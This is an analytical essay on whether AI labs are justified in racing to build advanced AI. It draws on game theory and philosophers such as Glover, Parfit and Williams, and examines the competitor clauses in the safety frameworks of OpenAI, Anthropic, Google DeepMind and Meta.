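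Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept much of the case for racing but reject its conclusion. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. They argue that a race is more dangerous than its supporters admit, even for the winner. Racing would leave less time for safety research on each generation of AI. Tests that reveal a dangerous system are of little use to a country that would lose too much by stopping. Even if the technical problem of controlling AI were solved, other dangers would remain, such as a rival starting a war to avoid defeat. They therefore lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1.

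They then question whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. A small lead might not be enough, and it might not last, because rivals could steal the leading model or sabotage the computers that run it. Supporters reply that self-improving AI could turn a small lead into a huge one, but rapid improvement would also make it harder for the winner to stay in control. The two philosophers lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same value as when neither country races, and conclude that racing is no longer dominant.

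This result is more limited than it sounds, because in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised table, a country does better by racing if its rival races, and equally well either way if its rival holds back. They don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and their case against racing relies heavily on the claim that a country can influence what its rival does.

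Even if the United States had good reason to race, that alone wouldn't justify any one American lab in racing, because the other American labs might keep the country's lead without that lab.

### How a belief in the race can fulfil itself

All these arguments depend on what each side expects from the other, and expecting a race can cause one. Suppose two labs with an L of 400 each think there is a 50 percent chance that the other will be careful. Both are careful, because that is above the 31 percent they need. Then the head of one lab tells a conference that nobody in the industry will ever slow down. The other lab lowers its estimate to 25 percent and speeds up. The first lab sees this and speeds up too, which appears to confirm what its head said.

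An observer who saw two labs racing couldn't tell from that alone whether they were in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, where each would have slowed down if it had expected the other to. The executives might not know either. Musk's advice to overestimate competitors is especially risky in an assurance game, because a lab that wrongly expects its rival to race helps start a race that neither wanted.

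Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see the same danger between states. A country that races gives its rival a reason to fear defeat and may convince it that mutual restraint is impossible. They argued in 2025 that no full race to AGI was under way yet, pointing out that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and that researchers still moved between countries. If they were right, a government that declared a race could have helped start one. Bessent's claim that China wouldn't pause carries the same risk, because Chinese officials could hear it as a statement of American plans.

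Changing expectations won't end every race. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides race even if each fully trusts the other to hold back, so they need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for going too fast. Trusting a rival that is determined to race can also be disastrous. But an executive who says rivals will never slow down should have evidence about those particular rivals, because saying it can help make it true.

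### Best for the lab, but not necessarily excused

Even if a lab really is in a prisoner's dilemma, that shows only that speed serves the lab, because the payoffs leave out everyone else. Suppose L is 100, so that speed is dominant, and the public would also lose 10,000 in a disaster. A lab that speeds up to match a fast rival raises its own expected payoff from 5 to 30, a gain of 25. It also raises the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, so the public, which had no say, loses 500 on average, 20 times what the lab gains.

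An official who is sure of not getting caught may do best by taking every bribe, whatever other officials do. Taking bribes is then a dominant strategy, but that would not excuse the official. To have a good excuse, someone has to show that refusing would have harmed them more than we can reasonably expect anyone to bear. The careful lab in this example still comes out slightly ahead, with 5, so it has lost most of its market but has not been ruined. A country facing conquest would have a much better excuse if it had good reason to believe the threat was real.

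The lab might reply that the public would have faced most of the danger anyway, which is a moral argument and has to be answered as one. A lab in an assurance game would also have done better to slow down if its rivals had, so others can fairly ask what it did to find out whether they would slow down.

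## "If we don't build it, someone else will" as a moral argument

A lab that says the public would have faced most of the danger anyway is using a defence common in the arms trade. According to Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, Prince Charles allegedly defended an appearance at a Dubai arms fair by saying that if Britain didn't sell the weapons, "someone else will". The former foreign secretary Philip Hammond made a similar case. This is the no-difference argument, that an act is not wrong if the same outcome would have happened without it.

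The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In one of his examples, a scientist takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research but says, correctly, that somebody else would take the job. Glover points out that the same argument would permit working as a hired killer or a police torturer, since somebody can always be found to do those jobs. Few people would accept the argument from a torturer, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it, especially for a consequentialist, who judges acts only by their consequences.

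Applied to an AI lab, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If this lab doesn't build the system, another lab will.
2. The outcome would then be no better than if this lab had built it.
3. A bad outcome gives this lab a moral reason not to build the system only if holding back would lead to a better one.
4. Nothing apart from the outcome makes it wrong to build the system.
5. Therefore, this lab does nothing wrong by building it.

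### Whether someone else really will

A lab can often reasonably predict that someone else will build something similar, as it could for chatbots in late 2022. But it also needs to predict how soon, because a rival that has been copying the lab's ideas might take much longer without them.

The prediction that someone else will build it may also be true only because people accept the argument, much as expecting a race can cause one. If the only two labs able to build a dangerous system each decide that building it is permissible because the other will do it anyway, both predictions come true, though neither would have come true if both labs had thought it wrong and stopped.

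Glover doesn't think it helps to ask what would happen if everyone reasoned this way. He cites the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the answer depends on how fully we describe the act. It would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons. But if scientists did so only when an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job, there would be no more weapons than if they had refused. So if we describe the act fully, we reach the same verdict as when we consider the consequences of one scientist's choice. If we leave out what other people will do, the verdict changes, but following it can be dangerous. Glover's example is a state that disarms because it would be best if every state did, and is then destroyed because no other state has.

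### Whether the outcome would be the same

In *Against Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams describes a case in which the replacement would be worse. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist, who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

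George has a reason to accept the job because someone else will take it if he refuses, but Glover lists other effects that could count against accepting. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, while the other candidates might not have cared how useful their work was. Refusing on principle may make weapons research slightly less respectable among colleagues. Refusing also leaves the scientist free to campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job planning to work as slowly as possible would have to deceive people for years, and might find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

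These effects don't always outweigh the reasons for accepting. Glover imagines an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no hope of other work, who might do more good by taking the job. A refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could have a great effect, but most people attract much less attention. Williams also thinks that George is not prominent enough to set a precedent. The head of a frontier lab is much closer to Russell than to George in prominence. If a leading AI company stopped because it thought its product might kill everyone, legislators, investors and its rivals' employees would notice.

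One lab's decisions can also change how fast the others go. Glover calls it a "spiral" when each person's act makes others more likely to do the same. When people sell a currency, for example, confidence in it falls and more people sell. ChatGPT's release similarly led Google to hurry its own chatbot. Restraint might spread the same way, but Glover warns that we can rarely tell where a spiral will begin or how quickly it will grow. A lab therefore can't count on its rivals to slow down if it does, but it also can't assume that they would have gone just as fast without it.

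A seller can add to the harm people suffer even if someone else would supply the same product. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020), Christensen argues that selling weapons to an oppressive regime can harm its victims through what the sale expresses, as well as through the weapons. This expressive harm adds to what the victims already suffer, even if another country could supply the same weapons.

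A lab might instead concede that it makes a difference but say the difference is too small to matter. Glover replies that a contribution can look tiny beside a huge problem and still be large in itself. A lab that raised the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would add about eight million expected deaths.

Other contributions are tiny. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The following week, to ease their consciences, each bandit takes a single bean from each of the 100 plates. Nobody would notice losing one bean, so no bandit has noticeably harmed anyone, but the villagers are just as hungry as the week before. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, we should hold each person to a share of the total instead of counting every share as zero.

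In *Against the no-difference argument*, Elga (2023) proves a similar result. A machine causes a victim discomfort, and a thousand people can each turn it up by one level. The victim can't feel the difference between one level and the next, but level 1,000 is horrible. Suppose that no single step makes the victim worse off, and that an act is permissible if it is certain not to make the victim worse off. If a fair lottery picks a level from 0 to 999, these assumptions make it permissible to raise every possible result by one level. But doing so replaces a one-in-a-thousand chance of no discomfort with an equal chance of the worst discomfort, and leaves every other chance the same. The new lottery is clearly worse for the victim, so the two assumptions can't both be true.

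A consequentialist can accept all these replies, because each describes a way the act may make the outcome worse. But none of them refutes the argument if a rival would have done the same thing at the same time, with the same effect on everyone else.

### When several people cause the same harm

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes two people who shoot a third at the same moment. Either bullet would have killed the victim, so neither shooter made a difference to whether the victim died. It would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. The death is overdetermined, meaning it had more than one sufficient cause.

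Parfit's solution is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it does no harm by itself. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson, 2004), Parfit thought it was a mistake to look only at the effects of each act. He also imagined torturers who each add too little pain for any victim to notice. The New Statesman quotes him as writing that in such a case "we must appeal to what the torturers together do".

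Philosophers dispute whether consequentialists can accept Parfit's solution, though consequentialists have good reason to want one. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains that such acts seem wrong precisely because the results are bad when enough people do them, but consequentialists can't condemn an act that makes no difference. The philosopher Frank Jackson held that the morality of an act depends on the difference it makes, and on that view Parfit's solution fails.

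In *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, Barry and Øverland take Jackson's side seriously. They imagine a man, Robinson, who drowns when 51 people shovel garden waste into the lake around his island. One of them, Tom, knows that the other 50 would have flooded the island without him. A sceptic would say that Tom did nothing wrong, and that we feel otherwise because shovelling waste into a lake is usually harmful or because we can seldom be so certain in real life. But suppose somebody could still save Robinson by imposing a heavy burden on the shovellers. Most people would think it fairer to burden Tom than a bystander, which is hard to explain if Tom had no duty to avoid contributing.

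Tiefensee (2019), in *Why Making No Difference Makes No Moral Difference*, tries to answer the sceptic without giving up consequentialism. In her example, Charles drives for pleasure and says that climate change will happen whether he drives or not. Tiefensee divides everyone's emissions into groups, each just large enough to cause climate change. Charles's driving is then a necessary part of one group, and so part of the cause, even though another group would have been enough without it. She argues that this overdetermination is morally arbitrary and so doesn't remove his reason to stop. She also points out that passing responsibility to governments won't solve the problem, because each government can say that its own laws make no difference. Bessent's claim that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't is a version of that argument.

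A contribution can also make a bad outcome harder to prevent. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, describes this as making the outcome more "secure". Preventing a dangerous system means persuading one lab to stop if only one is building it, and all four if four are. The fourth lab may not have changed what happened, but it removed some of the ways people could have prevented it.

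The example in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* (Sartorio, 2004) comes closest to the case of two labs that each blame the other. Two workers at a chemical plant are in separate rooms and can't talk to each other. They can prevent an explosion only if both press a button at the same time. Each keeps reading a magazine instead, and the plant explodes. Neither could have prevented the explosion alone, because the other didn't press. If that excused one worker, it would excuse both, even though the explosion happened because both behaved badly. Sartorio concludes that they share responsibility. If the second button had been automatic and had jammed, the remaining worker would be responsible for not trying but not for the explosion.

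A lab that treats its rivals' speed as a fact of nature is treating them like the jammed button, when they are more like the other worker. The comparison is imperfect because neither worker could find out what the other would do, while labs can watch one another and negotiate. A lab whose rivals had refused its offer to stop together would have a much better defence than either worker.

The examples of the shooters and the workers are less useful for judging George because only one chemist gets the job. If George takes it, the chemist who would have replaced him does nothing, so there is no set of harmful acts to which both contribute. But several frontier labs are building powerful systems at once, so a lab could share responsibility for a disaster it couldn't have prevented. Stopping might still have helped no one, and whether the lab should have stopped depends partly on whether its presence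 made the disaster more or less likely.

### Taking part in a wrong

Some people think it can be wrong to take part in something terrible even if taking part makes no difference. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally join in a collective wrong are accountable for what the group does. His argument applies better to people inside a lab than to rival labs. A researcher who takes a job at OpenAI joins its project and can't escape responsibility just because another applicant would have done the same work. But OpenAI and Google don't share a project, since each is trying to beat the other.

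Williams gives a different reason for refusing. He thinks each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, as opposed to other people's, and that utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, leaves this out. Glover associates a similar idea with the Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come to rule the world, but not through him.

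A strict consequentialist can't accept either reason. Glover objects that people who refuse on these grounds may avoid doing wrong themselves while others suffer as a result. He discusses another of Williams's examples, in which a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers about to shoot 20 prisoners. Their captain offers to free 19 of the prisoners if Jim shoots the other one himself. Williams claims only that it isn't obvious that Jim should accept, not that he should refuse. Glover thinks that a man who could not bring himself to shoot would show an admirable character but make the wrong decision. The same could be true of a researcher who quits a lab on principle, if someone more reckless then takes over.

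### The lesser-evil argument

Jim's choice does make a difference, because 19 people live if he shoots. The lesser-evil argument for building AI has the same form. On this view, a careful lab should build the dangerous technology because a less careful lab will build it otherwise. Altman made a version of this argument when he told Musk that someone other than Google should build AI first, and Anthropic's founders made another.

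The lesser-evil argument is stronger than the no-difference argument because it gives a positive reason to take part. But a lab can't consistently rely on both. If the lab's care can improve the outcome, its haste can worsen it, so the lab can't also claim that the result would have been the same without its involvement.

Jim also has two advantages over a lab. He can be fairly sure what will happen if he refuses or accepts, and the prisoners are begging him to accept. A lab can only estimate how its decision will affect the risk, and most of the people it might endanger have never been asked.

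Suppose the risk of an AI disaster is 20 percent without a particular lab. If the lab joins the race and leads it, the risk falls to 12 percent, because the lab uses its lead to take more precautions than its rivals would. If it joins and doesn't lead, the risk rises to 24 percent, because another competitor makes everyone hurry.

Let *q* be the chance that the lab will lead if it joins. The overall risk, in percent, is then 12*q* + 24(1 − *q*), or 24 − 12*q*, which is below 20 only if *q* is more than one third. A lab with a 50 percent chance of leading lowers the risk to 18 percent by joining, but one with a 20 percent chance raises it to 21.6 percent, even if its intentions are good.

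The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what a lab has to estimate. The lab must show that it is safer than its rivals, that it is likely enough to lead, and that it doesn't speed them up too much. The table shows how likely the lab must be to lead, given the other assumptions.

| Assumption | Risk if it stays out | Risk if it joins and leads | Risk if it joins but doesn't lead | Chance of leading must exceed |
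|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20% | 12% | 24% | 33% |
| The lab is less careful than it thought | 20% | 16% | 24% | 50% |
| It speeds up its rivals more than it thought | 20% | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Its staff could reduce the risk by working outside the race | 16% | 12% | 24% | 67% |
| All three changes | 16% | 19% | 27% | No chance is high enough |

A lab that claims to be safer needs to compare itself with the company that would otherwise lead, rather than with the average competitor. If that company is also fairly careful, the benefit of taking its place may be small. The lab also has to stay careful under pressure, which is unlikely in Armstrong and colleagues' model when a rival is close behind.

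Labs could easily overestimate their chances of leading. If four labs each think they have a 40 percent chance, each would conclude from the original example that it should join, but their estimates add up to 160 percent. At most two labs in any race can have more than a one-in-three chance of leading it. Every lab may also believe it is the most careful, but only one can be right.

The effect on rivals is probably the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe what they would have done if the lab had stayed out. Google's reaction to ChatGPT shows that the effect can be large. Like Glover's scientist, a lab should also consider what its staff and money could have achieved elsewhere. Both might have gone into safety research or into campaigning for regulation that applied to every lab.

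A lab that was wrong to join the race may later be right to stay in it. Suppose it joined with only a 20 percent chance of leading and so raised the risk from 20 to 21.6 percent. By now its rivals have learned from its work and hired some of its researchers, so if it left, the risk would be 23 percent. Staying is then the better choice, but only because the lab made leaving riskier by joining.

Even good estimates wouldn't persuade everyone. On the common-sense view that Barry and Øverland describe, the greater good doesn't easily justify harming others. A lab that builds a dangerous system creates a risk, whereas a lab that stays out only fails to reduce a risk that others create. The lab could reply that if its participation makes everyone safer, everyone has a reason to want it. This seems a good reply if the estimates are sound, but the people at risk may reasonably want somebody other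 than the lab to check the estimates.

### Why the argument invites questions

The lesser-evil argument is a justification, not an excuse, because a lab that offers it claims to have chosen well. The lab is comparing joining the race with staying out, which assumes that it could have stayed out. The lab therefore can't also say that competition left it no choice.

If a lab claims to have chosen well, others can ask for evidence of how likely it thought it was to lead, how much it expected to speed up its rivals, and what it thought would happen without it. They can also ask what would change its mind. In the original example, a lab that has not yet joined should stay out if its chance of leading falls below one third. The threshold may be lower once it has joined, but a lab that can't describe any circumstances in which it would leave is no longer relying on a comparison of risks.

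Labs hold much of the relevant evidence and have commercial reasons to keep some of it secret, as Anthropic did when METR assessed its research. A lab in that position could be right that its presence lowers the risk, but it cannot expect the people it puts at risk to believe that unless it lets someone independent examine the evidence.

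## How labs make their safety rules depend on competitors

If a lab builds dangerous technology because a less careful rival would otherwise build it, the lab has to decide what to do about its own precautions when such a rival appears. Several labs address this in their published safety policies. A competitor clause in such a policy makes the lab's precautions depend on what rival labs do, while a unilateral commitment applies regardless of what they do. How much a competitor clause weakens the policy depends on what triggers it, who decides that the trigger has occurred, and what the lab may do next.

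### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" in an area if it could significantly worsen an existing danger, and "Critical" if it could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well.

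The competitor clause lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the same day as the full framework, sets four conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The full framework adds that OpenAI will share information to support its claim that it meets the last condition.

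Public acknowledgement is probably the most useful condition, because outsiders could see whether OpenAI had met it. OpenAI would judge the other conditions itself, and nobody outside the company has to agree that the rival was reckless. Its internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders accept or reject that advice, and a board committee oversees them.

Being more protective than a reckless rival is also a weak requirement. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a rival at 30. OpenAI could drop to 35 and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but it weakens as the rival gets worse. If criminals can already get dangerous help from the rival's model, getting it from OpenAI's as well adds less to the overall risk.

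A rival's conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions without triggering the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. The four conditions don't apply to this step, so a careless rival could make safeguards look adequate without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its requirements. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that OpenAI mostly doesn't specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If the normal standard is vague, outsiders will struggle to tell when OpenAI has relaxed it.

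The clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still appeared to be in force on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI was linking to the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, contains no such clause. Under it, OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, whatever its rivals do. But OpenAI wrote that it would keep using the Preparedness Framework as well.

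That day OpenAI announced the first model to reach the Critical level, Astra, which could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems. OpenAI had suspected since early August that Astra was at that level. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August.

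In these announcements, OpenAI never cited a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason to require less of itself. This is good evidence that a lab with a competitor clause can still accept delays. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. In mid-August 2026, with Astra already in training, it was still promising to do so.

### Anthropic's exceptions before 2026

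Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the policy defined levels of capability and the protections each required, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not provide those protections in time. GovAI adds that such policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

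The 2023 policy had a narrow exception. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, if a clearly bad actor such as a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to stop it. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments, and would explain its case publicly as far as it could.

Version 2, from October 2024, contained a much wider exception in a footnote. Anthropic could lower its own safeguards if another frontier developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding only a little to the risk. The other developer no longer had to be a rogue state, and catastrophe no longer had to be imminent. Anthropic would acknowledge the overall danger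 and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate, but it no longer promised to consult governments before lowering its safeguards.

Another lab competing for the same customers could trigger this exception. Anthropic did not include the change in its list of the most notable changes in version 2.0, and described the update as keeping the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. People who read only that summary would have thought the promise was firmer than it was.

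### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made competition part of the basic design. Anthropic wrote that the change was driven by a "collective action problem", in which parties each acting in their own interest produce a result they all like less than one they could reach together. The old policy had required Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, regardless of other developers. But the danger to society depends on every developer. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

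Anthropic then conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The difference is clearest for AI that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that no user, thief or insider could use it to cause a catastrophe, even with a government's backing. The developer should also show that the AI is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic itself promises to run ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the results. It expects to lead the industry but says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about AI this advanced.

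Anthropic promised results in its original policy, but these commitments are about effort. It could do everything on its own list, find the system still too dangerous by the standard it recommends for others, and go ahead without breaking its current policy.

In its place Anthropic introduced regular Risk Reports, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their dangers, and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as ambitious but not as "hard commitments". The roadmap has had some effect. Anthropic had given itself until January 2027 to build an internal system that would find ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October 2026. But a company can meet a goal like this without slowing down, so meeting it is little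 evidence of whether the company would stop.

### Three scenarios, and the one they leave out

Anthropic still makes some conditional promises to delay, in an appendix on competitors. The table follows the wording in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the automated-research threshold just described.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
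|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
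| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first scenario resembles the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. The second is the kind of offer that can help in an assurance game, since Anthropic promises to be careful if everyone else is. Anthropic hopes such commitments will help avoid an accidental race to the bottom.

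But neither promise covers the situation in which the pressure to hurry is greatest, a close race in which the rivals' precautions are poor or unknown. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are a month apart. One rival has published a convincing safety case, and the other has published nothing. Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and lacks strong evidence that both rivals are safe, so it has no obligation to delay, even if neither rival has done anything reckless.

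In this case, version 2 would have required Anthropic to keep its safeguards unless a rival was crossing a threshold dangerously, or about to. Under version 3, Anthropic has to delay only if there is strong evidence that every rival is safe, or that none is close. When Anthropic was unsure about its rivals, it used to have to keep its safeguards, and now it doesn't have to delay. Boisjoly complained of a similar reversal in the Challenger teleconference.

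Anthropic can still pause development whenever it thinks fit, as it clarified in version 3.1 of its policy, from April 2026. The policy now also says that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing even outside the three scenarios. A company that takes this seriously might behave better than one following a rigid rule. But if Anthropic doesn't pause, outsiders can't accuse it of breaking a promise, because it only promised to consider pausing.

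The updates since February have kept the three scenarios but changed the threshold that two of them depend on. Version 3.0 set the threshold at AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic later said the threshold would be crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI was plausibly responsible for doubling the overall rate of progress. In July it added that the second test would not be met if AI was greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing progress enough to keep the overall pace level.

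Anthropic made this change because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress suggests that this hasn't begun. But AI could now do a great deal of a lab's research without activating the competitor promises. A revision can be sensible and still make a rule easier to satisfy, so Feynman's warning about shifting criteria applies here.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) says the Financial Times reported in November 2026, just before Anthropic's share sale, that the company had activated part of the policy. If the automated-research threshold was the reason, the first two scenarios could now matter in practice. Anthropic would then have to assess how close its rivals were and how well they could contain the risk.

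### Marginal risk

Outside the three scenarios, Anthropic can use marginal risk analysis to justify going ahead. It defines this as arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

The argument can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose five labs each offer a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. One model would create a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and each additional model would add only half a percentage point, because an attacker needs only one. The total risk is then 12 percent. Any of the five labs can truthfully say that withdrawing its model alone would reduce the risk by just half a point. If all five withdrew, the whole 12 percent would disappear, but the labs' individual half points add up to only 2.5, so no lab counts the other 9.5 points as its own.

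This company procedure has the same problem as Parfit's two shooters. The word "unavoidably" implies that the other labs' risk is fixed, but those labs may be doing the same analysis and assuming that Anthropic's risk is fixed.

Anthropic has added some protections against abuse. It must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, so in this example an honest report would mention the 12 percent as well as the half point. If it relies partly on marginal risk when the industry-wide danger is high, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its rivals', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe the benefits of continuing. It must also list what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

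Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve a Risk Report. The most important protection is that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve the report if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The trust is independent of Anthropic's shareholders and helps choose the board. Requiring their approval gives people with less responsibility for products and sales a chance to refuse.

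The rule still has a weak point, because someone has to decide whether marginal risk played a "major" role. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about how to interpret the policy, so one of the two people who would otherwise approve the report may also decide whether it needs further approval. An outside reviewer could challenge that judgment, but Anthropic has to commission an external review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that the public could not assess its conclusions.

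Anthropic doesn't seem to have needed the argument about competitors for every danger. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the chapter on misaligned models bases its case for safety on eight claims about matters such as the models' hidden abilities and Anthropic's own monitoring. None of them relies on what competitors are doing.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's clause is shorter and looser than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company called the safety of frontier AI a global public good and argued that some precautions do much less for society if only one lab takes them. It therefore recommended those precautions to the whole industry. It also said that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

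This clause has no specific trigger. It is enough that others have failed to adopt similar rules, even if no rival has released anything dangerous. Google DeepMind didn't say who would decide whether this had happened, or promise to announce it. Anthropic drew far more criticism in 2026 for moving to a position that Google DeepMind had taken a year earlier in a sentence or two, partly because Anthropic had originally promised more.

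Meta built competition into its definition of danger instead. Under its Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, a model reached the highest risk level, "critical", only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario. Meta would then stop development if it could not reduce the danger. A model would not meet that definition if people could already cause the same catastrophe with a rival's model. Each dangerous release by another developer could therefore reduce the number of Meta's models that counted as critical, so Meta did not need a separate exception for competition.

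Both approaches have a reasonable basis. A lab would achieve nothing by withholding information available in any library, and the same may be true of withholding a capability that everyone already has. OpenAI limits this reasoning by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021 when it decides which capabilities to track. Other labs' later models can't remove a danger from that list, although they can still affect the safeguards OpenAI requires. A fixed date is a simple way to keep a standard from drifting with the market, much as NASA's O-ring standard drifted from flight to flight.

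### The defence of version 3.0, and the replies

Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic had not made a U-turn or simply given in to the market. He argued that stopping would help no one. He thought that if other labs went ahead anyway, a lab that stopped would probably lose its relevance, and continuing would not add to the danger. He also said that Anthropic would match or exceed its competitors if all of them were openly handling catastrophic risks well.

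The last step needs evidence that Kaplan's argument doesn't provide. A leading lab that continues may add little risk directly but still push its rivals to hurry, as OpenAI did to Google with ChatGPT. Marginal risk analysis tends to miss this effect because it compares the lab's models with those its rivals already have. To include it, analysts would need to estimate what the rivals would have built, and when, if the lab had slowed down.

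Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on the new policy, defended it in more detail in a forum post. He wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year and took significant responsibility for it. He acknowledged that people had understood the old policy as a promise to pause alone if necessary, and that Anthropic was partly to blame. But he pointed out that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He also thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

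A lab that must stop when a model crosses a threshold has a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. NASA's managers did something similar with the October 2002 foam loss. A lab that can admit a danger without having to stop may describe it more honestly. But this incentive is at least as much a reason to let someone outside the lab judge whether a model has crossed the threshold as it is to remove the requirement to stop.

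GovAI accepted that Anthropic faced a collective problem and argued that if one lab can't make AI safe by itself, Anthropic should, by its own reasoning, advocate more strongly for regulation. The policy reflects this only weakly. In version 2, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in making the case for regulation if it lowered its safeguards because of a rival. In version 3, it has to report what it did.

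Anthropic's advocacy has been mixed. Amodei has called for binding rules on frontier labs. But in October 2026 an Anthropic draft of a federal AI bill leaked, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it was "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so many state laws. A lab that cites the lack of common rules to justify relaxing its own should be especially careful not to weaken the rules that exist.

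Mowshowitz had already criticised version 3.0 when it appeared. He credited Anthropic with announcing the change before it had broken the old commitment in practice, but held that the company had still gone back on promises people relied on and had made future trust and coordination harder. Some of those people may have taken jobs at Anthropic or supported it politically because of its policy. The footnote in version 2 is only a partial answer to them, since Karnofsky himself conceded that the public had a different impression.

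The damage to coordination may matter more than the unfairness, especially if the labs are in an assurance game. Anthropic's promise to stop was the best known, so withdrawing it gives other labs less reason to believe any such promise, including a new one that Anthropic might want to negotiate. Anthropic could answer that a promise nobody expected it to keep would have been worth even less.

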